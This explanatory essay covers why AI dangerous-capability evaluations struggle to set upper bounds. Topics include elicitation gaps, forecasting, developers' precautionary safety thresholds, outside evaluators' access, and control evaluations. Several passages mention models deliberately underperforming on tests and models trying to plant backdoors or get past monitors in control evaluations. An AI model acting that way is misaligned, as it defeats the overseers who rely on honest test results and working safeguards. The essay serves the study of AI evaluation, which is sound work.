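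Whether each step is harder than the last depends partly on whether one measures the steps as ratios or differences. If successive models have horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, the horizon doubles at every step, and a model may always be able to supervise a successor with twice its horizon. But the gap between successive models grows from 10 hours to 40, so each step is harder if supervision means checking all the work that a model can do and its predecessor can't. The curve is the same in both cases, so it can't show which view is right.

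Irreversible failures also call for a much stricter margin. Suppose a developer's margin has a 5% chance of being too small at each test. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This might be tolerable if each mistake led to a limited incident and a better margin next time. For catastrophes, METR gives the example of a risk tolerance below 1% over a developer's whole lifetime, which it thinks may require less than 0.1% for each of the next few increases in scale. Forecasts that can be wrong by a factor of 2.7 within nine months do not justify that much confidence.

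## Whether a test can show that a model lacks a capability

A model that fails to break into a test server might still succeed with a different prompt, scaffold or budget, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. A successful break-in does show that the model can break into servers of that kind. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

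Repeated attempts can put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but only for the set-up tested. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts would very probably succeed at least once in 300, so after 300 independent failures testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. More attempts with the same set-up would not show what the model could do with a different one. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory). With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

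### Four premises

To get from failed tests to a claim of safety, a developer has to make further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set these out in *Declare and Justify* and examined them further in their second paper. Put briefly, they are:

1. The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. A model that could do the dangerous thing would also pass the proxy tasks.
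3. The testers brought out the model's full ability on those tasks.
4. Weaker "precursor" abilities appear before the dangerous ones, early enough for the testers to notice them.

A developer needs the premise about precursors if it is about to train a larger model, but not if it only wants to release its current one.

No test can show that the list of threats is complete, because testers only test for dangers that are already on it. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genomic data and notices biological threats that people have missed. Asking more experts makes the list longer, but the experts may all overlook the same threats. It is easier to defend the premise that the list is complete for human misuse, because the list only has to include what attackers might think of.

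The proxy tasks may fail to represent the danger even if the list is complete. A model that fails a test of writing its own attack code, for example, might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Testers also often divide a dangerous project into parts and test each part separately. A model that narrowly fails every part may look safe, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it could pick up the missing skills during the project from what it reads and tries.

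Most of the research has tried to support the premise that elicitation was adequate. The stress tests with password-locked models show that training can recover an ability that researchers measured and then hid. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out an ability that nobody has measured. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle get more out of a model than attackers would, because evaluators can start from a helpful-only version and train it further. Evaluators lose that advantage if somebody steals the weights, and they can't easily compare themselves with a hostile state, whose abilities are secret.

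To show that a model acting by itself lacks a capability, evaluators would have to be as good at using the model's abilities as the model is. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that fine-tuning can guarantee this, because nobody can supply examples of a kind of security flaw that people haven't discovered. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem if the model finds such a flaw at least once during training.

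The premise about precursors depends on timing. Suppose a developer tests its models at 8, 32 and 128 units of effective compute, and a precursor appears at 10 units. The test at 8 finds nothing, and the test at 32 finds the precursor. If the dangerous ability appears at 100, the developer has time to prepare. If it appears at 40, the developer has to stop before compute grows another 25%. If it appears at 30, the test at 32 finds both abilities at once, and the developer gets no warning. A new elicitation method could also produce both at once without any change in the model. The safety margins described earlier help if the gap between the two abilities is smaller than expected, but they can't help if the precursor doesn't appear first.

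### When a probability is enough

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts that evaluators can't prove what a model will never do under any future technique, but he thinks they can make a forecast good enough to act on. The developer would estimate a range for what the model could do with more elicitation. If the 95% upper bound of that range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model differently, even if the most likely value was below the threshold.

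To make the forecast, a team might record what it achieved with $1 million and ten person-years of elicitation work, then predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times that effort would achieve, allowing for better methods. Suppose a model scores 40 after the first $1 million, and the team expects 46 after $10 million, with an upper bound of 58. If the threshold is 55, the developer has to act because the upper bound exceeds it, even though the best guess is nine points below. Hobbhahn also wants evaluators to track the errors in their past forecasts and correct for them.

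Forecasting the gains from better elicitation works only if elicitation improves scores fairly regularly. If new scaffolds bring smaller and smaller gains, evaluators can extrapolate from past gains. But if a new method sometimes multiplies a score by ten, the forecast range must be so wide that its upper end crosses almost any threshold. There is evidence for both patterns. OpenAI tried several methods on gpt-oss in cybersecurity and none added more than four points, whereas Project Naptime added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score. The largest jumps have often come from giving a model something it lacked, such as suitable tools or a record of its own earlier reasoning, so forecasts are more believable for a model that already has these.

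Even a reliable upper bound covers only the dangers the evaluators measure. If there is a 10% chance that their tasks miss the real danger, a bound with 95% confidence supports at most about 86% confidence (0.95 × 0.9) that the model is below the threshold.

Another reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that failure on a much easier task is strong evidence. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* argues that a model that can't score well on a biology quiz is unlikely to be much help with a bioweapon. Evaluators don't need an accurate estimate of the elicitation gap if they are confident that it is smaller than the difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

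Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence is. Before the quiz, evaluators give a model a 10% chance of having the dangerous ability. They think that a model with the ability would fail the quiz 1% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12%.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that something would make even a capable model fail, such as a broken scaffold or deliberate underperformance. A model with the ability would then fail about 11% of the time, and the result would be about 1.3%, eleven times as high as before. Making the quiz easier would barely lower this figure, because almost all of the remaining doubt comes from faults that would affect a quiz of any difficulty.

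Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not strong evidence *on its own* that a model lacks it. Failures can still be informative. Nobody seriously worries, for example, that GPT-2 could plan an epidemic. Their conclusion is compatible with the argument from easy tasks, which needs tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous project and that the model still fails, even when evaluators have good reason to think it is trying.

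### What evaluators have conceded

Such tasks were becoming hard to find by late 2024. METR reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". In January 2025, METR said its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could not set robust upper bounds either. It had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, so even a firm bound would not have fully covered the version that OpenAI released. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, criticises benchmarks in general for failing to set robust upper bounds.

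An easy test can quickly stop being useful, as happened in biology. Lab-Bench, which includes questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, came out in July 2024. Transformer reports that by September o1-preview scored 75% on those questions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. A developer who had relied on failure at such questions to argue that a model couldn't help somebody make a weapon now needed a different argument, although a high score doesn't show that a model can.

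According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal essay, Anthropic's tests of automated AI research had ruled out the next safety level for earlier models, but by early 2026 they could not do so for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they answered no.

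These researchers knew the work and had used the model, so their opinion has some value. But they were few, and they worked for the company whose release of the model depended on the answer. METR (2026) raised related objections to the sample size and framing of another Anthropic survey, which covered staff use of models and appeared in the company's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research.

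Harder tests can restore some of the lost evidence, but they are getting more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so 50 tasks would cost $2.5 to $5 million before anyone had run a model on them. The METR researcher expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

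The same essay considers three alternatives. *Uplift studies* compare people with and without access to a model, but they can take months, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Outside forecasters may lack important information, and the public may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. Independent auditors with access to internal information could address both problems, but the public would have to trust them. None of these methods can produce a reassuring result for a model that is dangerous.

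### Thresholds that developers cannot rule out

Developers have responded by acting as if a model has crossed a threshold when they can't show that it hasn't. Anthropic did this for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections than its earlier models had needed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying its modelling suggested that it "might be possible" for somebody to use the model to try to make a more dangerous version of the flu.

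OpenAI followed the same approach in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in this area, as a precaution, according to the system card published in February 2026. *Path to Astra* explains that in August OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The August warning was useful because OpenAI could act on it without waiting for certainty. More than three weeks before the designation, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

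Requiring safeguards as a precaution, unless the developer can rule out the danger, also reduces the incentive to test carelessly. If a low score is enough to justify release, careless elicitation makes release easier by producing one. It helps the developer less under the precautionary approach, because a weak test rules out very little. The drawback is that some harmless models will have unnecessary restrictions, and people doing legitimate work in biology or computer security will have some requests refused.

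However, a developer that makes such a decision usually still relies on the argument that its model lacks the capabilities that would require the next level of safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 but said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Obsolete points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define the warning-sign tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. When Opus 4 was released, Anthropic's policy set out capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

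On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It is hard to test whether a model that can significantly help a capable group can also help it make a novel weapon, because a convincing test would involve inventing one. With Astra, OpenAI can no longer argue in cybersecurity that the model falls below the next threshold, because Critical is the highest level in its framework.

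### From inability to safeguards

A model that can do something dangerous may still be safe to release if safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so. Lawrence Chan of METR described this new argument to Transformer as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". In Clymer's diamond analogy, the developer stops arguing that the robber can't walk and argues instead that the jail is secure.

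Safeguards need different tests. Testers can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, including when users disguise them. In a *control evaluation*, they assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and check whether it succeeds. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compares this to a bank, which expects a few of its tellers to be dishonest and arranges its work so that they can't easily steal. Clymer's example, in which a model tries to plant backdoors without a monitor catching it, is a control evaluation.

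*Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results both with and without safeguards. Suppose two models, tested with safeguards, each give a useful answer to 2% of dangerous biology questions. Without safeguards, one answers 3% and the other 70%. A reader who sees only the first result would think the models equally safe, but an attacker who gets round the second model's refusals gains far more. Regulators need the result without safeguards to know how much a model's safety depends on the safeguards.

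Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry between success and failure. A red team that gets past a monitor has proved that the monitor can be beaten, while one that fails may have missed a better attack. The developer also still has to measure how capable the model is at defeating its safeguards, which again requires elicitation. But a developer can fix a safeguard, add another behind it and watch for attacks during use, whereas one relying on the model's inability has no other protection if the measurement was wrong.

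In early 2025, Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. A few months earlier, Geoffrey Irving of AISI had written that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. Developers have since had to rely on safeguards anyway. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

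Restrictions on customers don't protect anyone while the model is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, such as cars and children's toys. Somebody can steal a model before its release. A model can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Hobbhahn now argues that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

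### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators often work under conditions that make an upper bound even less credible. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They may have to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't give a model the large token budgets that recent models can use. Chan also told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

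More access helps most with the elicitation premise. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, though METR had to take the answers largely on trust. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not have ruled out either problem.

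METR extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

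| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what it hides.

Companies and evaluators had argued over these rights for weeks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies' concern about trade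 secrets is legitimate, but they also choose their own evaluators, and publication rights cannot correct that problem.

How much a redaction matters depends on what it removes. The cuts to METR's GPT-5 report covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. In answers to questions about the evaluation, Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of the company's pace, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

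A company can also leave evidence out of its own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February 2026 report. But that report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and the public could see only summaries of all three.

Redaction most weakens claims that a model can't do something. An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by publishing one convincing success, perhaps with the dangerous details removed. But to judge a claim that the model lacks it, readers need to know which threats, tools and training methods the testers tried, how much they spent, and why each attempt failed. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and for now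 needs the company's approval to publish. Outsiders who see no objections from SecureBio therefore can't tell whether it had any. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.
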